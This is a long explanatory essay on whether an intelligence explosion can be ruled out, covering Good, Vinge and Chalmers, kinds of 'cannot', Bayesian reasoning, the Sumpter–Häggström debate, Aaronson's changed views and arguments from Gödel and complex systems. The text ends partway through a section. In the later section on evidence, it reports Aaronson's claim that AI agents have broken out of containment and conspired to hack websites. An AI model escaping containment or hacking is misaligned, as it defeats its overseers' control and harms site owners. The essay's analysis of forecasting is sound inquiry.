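# Can an intelligence explosion be ruled out? Unproved claims, fusion power and long-range technology forecasts

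## What is being claimed, and what it would mean to rule it out

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress take months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Statisticians, science-fiction writers, philosophers and economists have argued about the idea since the late 1950s.

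Suppose an AI company hands nearly all of its research to its own systems next January, and by summer they finish what its human researchers would have needed five years to do. Nobody has proved that this will happen or that it can't. People who argue from this lack of proof tend to switch between several claims that are all called an "intelligence explosion", and between several meanings of "cannot".

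### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good outlined the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

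By Good's definition, the machine beats every human at designing machines, so it can produce something no human could, if anything better is possible. This supports only one round of improvement. It doesn't establish how large the next improvement would be, how long it would take, or whether improvements would continue. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't settle these questions. He also judged it more probable than not that someone would build a machine that meets his definition within the twentieth century.

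The word "singularity" has a different origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the word in a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. A technological singularity in his sense is the point at which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee, which does not require anything to become infinite.

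Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the claim more definite. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that closes in about four years. He also described how a singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work it requires. But he thought that if a singularity was possible, it was certain to happen, because each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

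The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful about that last step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises, so that a doubter has to say which one is false. His "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

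1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon afterwards.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Machine learning is probably extendible. Ordinary reproduction is not, because people can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Copying brains isn't either, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original.

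The argument depends most on the step to AI++. This step requires a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion. Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he finds proportionality plausible. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) argues that the case for an explosion rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that Chalmers's defence fails to rescue it.

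Chalmers attaches the rider "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motives: people may decide not to build AI+, governments may prevent it, or an AI+ may see no advantage in creating its own successor. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to stop the process, which is close to the opposite of Vinge's view.

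Chalmers's argument is about what intelligent systems will be able to do. Because of the rider, a critic who expects a war or a ban has not contradicted it, though that critic may be right that no explosion is coming. The argument also allows long timescales, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept all four lines and still deny that years' worth of progress will ever happen in months.

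### Four claims that share a name

At least four different claims go by the name of intelligence explosion or singularity. In rough order of strength:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds itself, because better AI is also better at improving AI.
3. Years of progress fit into months.
4. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date.

AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of the subject, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists examples: AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, has helped to write the code of new AI systems, and has run experiments to improve them. Ord leaves open how far this goes.

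*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), separates the system being improved from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A system can get better at its tasks with every version while the improver stays as its human designers left it. A self-feeding speed-up requires the improver to get better too, and rising scores on ordinary tasks do not establish that.

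Fitting years of progress into months depends less on the feedback loop than the usual telling suggests. The 49 generations of 10% each would take about a century at two years per generation but about four years at one month per generation, even though the feedback is equally strong in both cases. Progress can also be compressed without any runaway. In Ord's example, AI research follows the path it would have followed anyway, but always ten times as fast, so the world gets a decade of progress every year. Ord still regards this as enough to introduce many of the dangers.

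A separate claim is that growth would become infinite in a finite time. Chalmers quotes a neat argument for it that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is exactly 4, so after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and some of the growth equations that economists apply to AI have one.

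Under currently accepted physics, computing speed cannot become infinite, as Chalmers says right after setting out the argument. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it literally would. Modellers expect the curve to fit for a while and then fail, much as a doubling rule fits bacteria in a dish until the dish is full. A critic who objects that nothing physical grows without limit is therefore right, but refutes a claim with few if any defenders. AI could still speed up AI research, each improvement could still make the next one faster, and progress that once took years could take months before the curve flattened.

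### Kinds of "cannot"

The word "cannot" has a similar range of meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that use "cannot" or a similar expression, each true for a different reason. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because the words contradict each other. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast.

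Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. It is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train traveling at 150 miles an hour. Something is practically possible if people can do it with the tools, money and time they have or could get. Each test is stricter than the one before, but only the result of the practical test can change over time, which matters a good deal for forecasts. For example, a trip that no current plane can make in an hour becomes practically possible in that time once someone builds a fast enough plane.

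Making years of AI progress in months is logically possible and would break no known law of physics. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is anywhere near the physical limit. So the serious dispute is about whether such progress is practically possible, given the chips, experiments, data and good ideas needed to keep the feedback loop running fast enough and for long enough.

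"Cannot" is also used to say that the evidence excludes something, as when a detective says "Fred cannot be the killer." People who say that an intelligence explosion cannot be ruled out are using the word in this sense, to mean that their evidence does not exclude one. Ord's mathematics implies that measurements over a limited stretch of the curve can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

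People also confuse "unproved", "improbable" and "impossible". If you post a parcel without tracking, its arrival is unproved, even though it has very likely arrived. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin is improbable, at about one chance in a thousand, but if a few thousand people try it, somebody will probably succeed. Pouring a litre of milk into a half-litre jug without spilling any is impossible. If Thorstad's charge of implausible growth assumptions holds, an intelligence explosion is improbable but not impossible.

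### Before and after the evidence

To say how improbable something is, one needs numbers for strength of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these numbers credences. They run from 0 to 1, and evidence changes them by a fixed rule. A person's prior is their credence in a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards.

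In the parcel example, suppose that 90% of such parcels arrive, and that your friend, on receiving one, sends thanks within a week half the time. At the start of that week there are three possibilities: it arrived and you will hear (45%), it arrived and you won't (45%), or it got lost (10%). If the week passes in silence, you can rule out the first possibility and scale up the other two until they sum to 100%. The silence is evidence of loss, and it lowers the chance that the parcel arrived from 90% to 45 out of 55, or about 82%.

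Ruling a claim out means giving an argument strong enough to bring its probability to zero or close to it. The difference matters because evidence raises a probability by multiplying it, and any multiple of zero is zero, so someone who starts at exactly zero can never learn otherwise, whatever happens. A probability of zero is reasonable for a logical contradiction, such as a married bachelor, but an argument against a claim about what engineers will manage to build should aim only to bring its probability close to zero.

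The 90% presumably came from the record of earlier parcels. Those parcels are the reference class, the past cases used to judge a new one. There is usually more than one possible reference class, such as all parcels or only those posted abroad in December, and they can give quite different probabilities. The choice is harder for an intelligence explosion because there are no earlier ones to count, so people have to use other cases, such as old predictions about AI or other technologies whose arrival experts repeatedly announced.

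The favourite comparison is with fusion power, which, according to an old joke, is always twenty (or thirty) years away. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) and Chambers's *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away* (2026) both apply the joke to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chambers's piece takes to mean AI that matches humans at most tasks. Believers use the comparison too. In the debate over a sceptical forum essay, *agi is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, one reply was that AGI is more like a bomb than a fusion reactor, because it would sustain itself once achieved.

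## Why "not proved" does not mean "impossible", and how little that settles

Neither side of that dispute has a proof. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously often start from this gap, and their argument works the same way for any event X:

1. Nobody has proved that X will happen.
2. Failing to prove that X will happen is different from proving that it won't.
3. So, as far as the missing proof goes, X is still possible.

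The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. But the third line needs its qualification, because something unproved can still be impossible. For example, nobody has proved that 91 is a prime number, and it can't be one, because it is 7 times 13. Anyone who wants to rule something out has to find a reason other than the missing proof.

Treating a lack of proof for one side as proof for the other is what logicians call an argument from ignorance. A doubter does this by saying that X won't happen because nobody has proved it will, and a believer does it by saying that we should expect X because nobody has shown it to be impossible.

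The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström met a milder form of the doubter's mistake in the comments on his 2013 blog post *No nonsense*. A reader objected that nobody had shown an intelligence explosion to be even physically possible. Häggström replied that it is a huge jump from "X has not been established" to "there is no reason to take X seriously", and that the evidence may well support only the first. The reader answered that the lack of a demonstration was enough by itself to reject the idea.

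The science-fiction writer Charles Stross doesn't treat "not proved" as "impossible". In *Three arguments against the singularity* he admits that he can't prove there will be no sudden take-off, because he would have to prove that something very complex, which nobody has really attempted, is impossible. He then argues separately that a take-off is unlikely. Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions is also a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the lack of proof for an intelligence explosion.

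### Why possibility supplies no number

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody has proved that the teapot is there, but failing to prove it is different from disproving it, so the teapot is still possible. This reasoning is as sound for the teapot as it is for AI, yet nobody should think the teapot at all likely. Any reason to worry about AI must therefore come from a different argument.

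The fact that nobody can rule a claim out doesn't justify giving it even a small probability. If it justified 5%, then the claim that the first intelligence explosion will begin in 2030 would get 5%, and so would the same claim for every other year up to 2060, since nobody can rule out any of them. Those 31 probabilities add up to 155%, but the total can't exceed 100% because at most one of the claims can be true. Any fixed probability for unrefuted claims fails in this way once there are enough mutually exclusive ones, so the probability has to be based on something else, such as a track record, a tested model or knowledge of how the thing would work.

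### Sumpter and Häggström

In October 2013 Häggström, whose readers complained that he gave futurist scenarios too much credit, invited the sceptic David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to write on his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) found nothing logically wrong with the arguments he had read. By "nonsense" he meant that they were scientifically useless and unconnected to anything anyone had observed.

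He explained this with a story about someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time. This visionary imagines chariots without horses, then tracks that cover the planet, then flying machines with bombs that can destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and say there is a harvest to bring in, so the visionary builds a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops. In the story, this is how science advances.

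The wild forecast came true, but Sumpter still sided with the neighbours. A passing chariot was no evidence about bombers, and given what people knew then, a wagon was far more probable than a bomber. He applied the same reasoning to his own time. He didn't know whether the intelligence explosion was "true or not", but he could think of more probable things, such as a person-sized robot that stays on its feet for two minutes in a light wind. He thought scientists should work on those, because they can make a prediction, test it and revise the model.

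Häggström replied the next day. He said he was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely and only wanted to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He found that it made two separate claims, that the topic is not scientific and that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. He noted that these are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can study the topic scientifically, calling an explosion unlikely is unscientific too.

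Häggström accepted Sumpter's test for whether a topic is scientific but thought that work on an intelligence explosion could pass it. Nobody in 2013 could directly test a claim such as "an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100". But climate scientists also make claims about the distant future that nobody can test yet, and they deduce them from things that people can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. People who write about an intelligence explosion can also reason from known facts, such as the growth of computing power or nature having produced intelligent life at least once. Häggström granted that climate science is incomparably better supported, but he attributed this to the study of intelligence explosions being a young field.

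He answered the point about likelihood with the example of the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had started 16 times and finished every time. He put his chance of finishing the next race at 0.97 and his chance of getting through the first 500 metres at 0.995. The full 21,097.5 metres is 42 times as long and many times harder, but by his estimates he was only about 2.5% less likely to complete it. So a task can be far harder than another without being far less likely to succeed.

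A reader objected that a half marathon only repeats the same 500 metres, and offered rockets as a better example. Engineers build on earlier work, so the difficulty of the first step was a poor guide to whether anyone would reach the Moon. Somebody who watched the pioneer Robert Goddard struggle to make a rocket fly straight for ten metres could have concluded that the trip was extremely improbable.

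Sumpter replied that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely. He had said that he didn't know, and that discussing it on the available data made no sense. He argued that running was a bad comparison because there is a good model of running, tested on Häggström and many people like him, that gives sensible predictions for 500 metres and for a full marathon. Nobody had such a model for an intelligence explosion. He could start from bioengineering, from trends in computer hardware, or from the programs that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but each starting point would need many quantities that he couldn't estimate. He would end up with a range of plausible models, only some of which would predict an explosion.

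After that the two mostly argued about the burden of proof. Sumpter said that Häggström had to provide data. Häggström replied that there was plenty of data that could inform a model but none that would settle the question, and asked which kind he meant. Sumpter meant data to inform a model, and he thought that the existing work had far too little of it. He contrasted it with Darwin's work, since Darwin had spent five years sailing round the world and had talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. Häggström suggested that they simply disagreed about how much one could acceptably deduce from limited data, and that he would accept more deduction because the question was so important.

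Häggström's half marathon example refutes any inference from "much harder" to "much less likely", which the chariot story seems to rely on. People eventually built both wagons and bombers, so the two weren't competing outcomes. We can know that the bomber was less probable than the wagon without knowing whether its probability was one in a billion or one in two. But Sumpter was right that the 0.97 comes from 16 finishes in 16 starts, and there is no such record for an intelligence explosion. That is a good reason not to give a firm probability, but it hardly supports one near zero. If some plausible models predict an explosion and others don't, someone who can't choose between them should settle on a probability somewhere in the middle.

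Sumpter's appeal to the burden of proof doesn't change this. A burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, and an acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant is probably innocent. Forecasters have no such default verdict, because "AI will keep improving at roughly its present pace" is also a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as a forecast of an intelligence explosion does.

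Doubters have a better way to argue for a low starting probability. The philosopher Dan Williams begins his case for scepticism by observing that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. People can check how often such claims have come true in the past. Even so, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says he knows of no knockdown argument for scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong.

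### Aaronson's doubt about distant goals

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argued that the "argument from absence of counterarguments" loses force the further into the future it reaches. This is the argument that something may be achievable because nobody has found a reason why it can't work. Aaronson wrote that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way some unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He didn't claim to know what the discovery would be, and he applied the same doubt to quantum computers, his own field.

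Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance each decade of discovering a fatal obstacle to a project. The chance that they find none is 90% for a project one decade away, but only about 35% (0.9^10) for a project ten decades away. A lack of known objections today is therefore much weaker support for the distant project.

But the argument works only if the goal is far away, which was the point in dispute. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", while allowing for surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that building it was hard. Physicists know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure there is no shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well.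 Yudkowsky added that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years away.

Aaronson answered that he was offering only a probabilistic guess, which anyone who reasons with probabilities has to make. He also disputed the history, saying that physicists in the 1930s understood fairly quickly that a bomb was feasible, but only by turning a whole country into a uranium factory. And he doubted that AI had one missing key. He expected a million little keys, each opening a door with more locked doors behind it. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that people were ignorant about the subject, but said that study could reduce their ignorance a good deal and that academics neglected the subject mainly because they thought it silly.

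In the same comments, Aaronson said that proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a second or less would be a clear mark of greater-than-human intelligence. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it while working with the company's model Claude. That is well short of the one-second test, but it came 18 years after a post that guessed even human-level AI would take centuries.

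Aaronson has since changed his mind. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese profile, recounts a 2009 debate in which he told Yudkowsky that no scientific principle ruled out superhuman AI but that it might take thousands of years. By 2023, according to the profile, he thought he had been wrong to assume the world would stay as it was and to put the whole burden of proof on people who predicted upheaval. His original point about distant goals still holds, even though he misjudged how distant this one was.

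### When silence is evidence

A lack of evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the evidence would have turned up by now if the claim were true. That is why it mattered that the friend with the untracked parcel sent no thanks.

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a prior of 0.30. They think that if one is coming, there is a 30% chance that a clear early sign would have appeared by now, and that if none is coming, no sign would appear. They look and find no sign. The probability that an explosion is coming but has given no sign yet is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the probability that none is coming is 0.70. The posterior is therefore 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.70), or about 0.23.

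If the sign had been 90% likely by now, its absence would have cut the probability to about 0.04. If nobody could have expected a sign yet, the probability would have stayed at 0.30. "There's no sign of it" can therefore be a strong argument or a worthless one, depending on how likely a sign would have been by now. People who make the argument usually leave that estimate out.

An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do a large share of AI research. Before such AI existed, nobody would have seen an explosion whether or not one was possible, so its absence then is no evidence that it is impossible. This is the flaw in an objection quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which compares technological singularities to extraterrestrial life: if they were there, "we would have seen it by now."

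Mathematics has a similar case in ω, the exponent that describes the fastest way to multiply two large square grids of numbers. If the grids have n rows, the work grows roughly as n to the power ω. The school method has an exponent of 3, and ω can't be lower than 2, because there are n² numbers to write down in the answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that for decades colleagues were extremely confident that ω was exactly 2. He doubted it, although he had no strong argument for a higher value. In November 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that ω is 9/4. Decades without a proof that ω exceeds 2 had been weak evidence that it doesn't, because such a proof was bound to be extremely hard to find. Aaronson had expected it to be about as hard as P versus NP, the central open problem of his field.

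A recent argument about AI research is harder to judge. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam gave the lack of any signs of acceleration as one reason for scepticism, though he added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so (Naam, 2026). Looking for signs of acceleration is sensible, because by 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research and a strong feedback loop ought to leave some trace.

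Six weeks later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported such a trace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*,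 published on the same blog as Naam's piece, points out that readers therefore have to guess how much of the assessment to believe.

Much of this evidence was inside one company, where outsiders couldn't see it, so the silence in September was weaker evidence than it seemed. A doubling in the pace of research is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AI could cause it simply by being a good tool, without an intelligence explosion following. If a doubling were 90% likely when an explosion is coming and 60% likely when it isn't, seeing one would raise a prior of 0.30 to only about 0.39.

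If the absence of the sign lowers the probability of a claim, its appearance must raise it. In the example with the prior of 0.30, there was a 9% chance that the sign would appear and raise the probability to 1, and a 91% chance that it would not appear, which lowers the probability to 0.23. The average of those two results, weighted by their chances, is exactly the original 0.30.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses many of his fellow sceptics of breaking this rule. He recalls that twenty years ago they said there would be plenty of warning before AI took over. The time to panic, they said, would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. He says these things have now happened, that he was wrong, and that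 people who keep naming new signs after the old ones have appeared are playing a "shell game".

Aaronson is right that such people should update their views, but how much depends on the claim. He concludes that the singularity has already started, in something like Vinge's loose sense. Solving hard mathematics is less direct evidence that years of AI progress will fit into months, since an AI could be superb at proofs and still be held back by a shortage of chips or experiments.

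### How far to trust an impossibility proof

Even if somebody produced an argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible, it might contain a mistake, so accepting it wouldn't quite justify a probability of zero. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to account for this possibility in scientific reports on catastrophic risks.

An argument is either sound or unsound. X can therefore happen in two ways: the argument is sound and X happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and X happens. The chance of X is the sum of the two. To get each part, multiply the chance of being in that situation by the chance of X in that situation:

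P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The upright bar means "given that". A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion supplies only P(X | sound), because that figure depends on the report being sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

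For a proof of impossibility, P(X | sound) is zero, so only the second part is left. If someone trusts the proof at 95% and would give X a 20% chance if the proof fails, they should give X a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, even though they believe a proof that X can't happen. If they had a second, independent proof that they trusted equally, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. If X still had a 20% chance in that case, its probability would drop to 0.05%.

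Allowing a 5% chance that a careful argument is wrong may be reasonable, because errors are more common than most people would guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals give. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11% of their statistical results. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

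High stakes and good physics don't prevent mistakes either. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States started up, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating an exotic kind of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk they calculated. They did make a mistake, by treating the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed this flaw, which turned out to be harmless because the corrected analysis gave an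 even smaller risk.

Physicists have sometimes gone much further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is conditional on the whole analysis being correct.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and in the calculations. A computer can now check every line of a mathematical proof, which brings the chance of a calculation error close to zero. It can't check whether the "machine" in an impossibility theorem behaves like the AI systems that companies build. Someone might be 98% sure of the theory behind such a proof, 97% sure that the model fits real AI if the theory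 is right, and entirely sure of the mathematics. Their confidence in the whole argument would be 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%.

### Does every absurd claim get a floor?

If every argument might be flawed, it seems that no claim can have a probability of zero, and even the orbiting teapot must be given a 1% chance. The rule would then be useless, because it would bring back the fixed allowance that failed with the 31 start dates.

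The rule gives almost everything a probability above zero, but those probabilities can differ greatly. The 1% came from multiplying the 5% chance of a flawed proof by a 20% chance of X without that proof. For the teapot, the second number is tiny, because even if every argument against it were flawed, there would still be no known way for a china teapot to have got into orbit around the sun. If that chance is one in a billion, the result is one in twenty billion. People can also estimate very small probabilities correctly when they understand the process well. Ord and colleagues borrow Yudkowsky's example that if nobody could get odds below one in a million right, nobody could run a lottery.

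They also consider whether their rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This reply addresses what to do, which is a separate question from what to believe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk, discusses the related fear that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough claimed disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything.

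The rule also lowers the confidence of people who expect an intelligence explosion. Suppose an argument concludes that an explosion is 99% likely. Someone who is 60% confident in the argument, and would otherwise put the probability at 10%, should arrive at 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or about 63%. Doubt about an argument moves the probability back towards what the person would have believed without it.

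That fallback belief is the weak point, because the rule can't show whether it is right. In the impossibility example, someone who thinks the 20% should be 2% gets a final answer of 0.1% instead of 1%. The fallback for a lottery can come from a well-understood process, and for a half marathon it can come from earlier races. For an intelligence explosion, it has to come from growth models and the record of earlier forecasts, which is roughly where Sumpter got stuck in 2013. The other number, how much to trust an impossibility proof, depends on the particular proof.

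## Attempts to prove that it cannot happen

Most of the proposed proofs are arguments that no computer can match the human mind, so the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion could never start. Other critics accept that machines may outdo people and deny only that this would lead to runaway improvement.

But an intelligence explosion only needs machines that are good at AI research, which is largely mathematics, programming and experiments on computers. Even if someone proved that no computer will ever write a great novel, AI might still make years of progress in that research in months.

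### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that can handle simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For any such set of rules, he showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves. Consistent rules therefore can't prove it, which makes it true.

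The philosopher J. R. Lucas, quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are essentially different from machines. He reasoned that a computer follows formal rules, so for any consistent computer there is a sentence that it can't prove but that we can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out.

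The weak step is "we can see". Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could tell this about rules complicated enough to reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning. Human reasoners may also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. If people are inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't limit them, nor does it limit a computer that makes mistakes and corrects them.

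The standard test for arguments like this one is to ask why they don't rule out humans. Yudkowsky mentions it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Penrose can answer that brains do something computers can't. But as Chalmers replied, Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism. If its power comes from unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build machines that exploit them.

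Even if Lucas were right, his argument wouldn't count against any version of the explosion claim. Each computer would only be unable to prove certain sentences, such as a peculiar one about its own rules, and AI research doesn't depend on proving those. Computers can even do research on the kind of limit Gödel found. According to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), Jeffrey Ketchersid used agents running on Claude in October 2026 to show that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine the value of the number BusyBeaver(335).

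### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, which would also rule out any explosion that starts from it. Their main premises are that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. They argue that such a model is impossible because the system's parts keep changing how they interact and its behaviour never settles into a stable statistical pattern.

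William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, disputed this in his review *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that current mathematics can't perfectly model the mind. They hadn't ruled out that other mathematics could do better, or shown that a perfect model is needed. Weather is also a complex system, and forecasters make useful predictions several days ahead without modelling it perfectly.

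The second objection matters more, because companies build AI by training a program on examples or letting it practise, not by writing down equations for the brain. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without being given a model of a human player. Learning from examples only works while the future resembles them, and someone defending the book could point this out. But the same limit applies to people, who also learn from experience, so by Yudkowsky's test the argument proves too much.

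If Landgrebe and Smith are right about perfect models, nobody will ever make an exact digital copy of a person. Emulating the brain, one of Chalmers's two routes to AI, would then be impossible, or at least much harder. But training could still produce a program that improves AI software.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The most precise impossibility argument so far is about training. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They make her job much easier than it would be in real life. She has perfect data, with as many examples as she wants of situations paired with things people might do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist.

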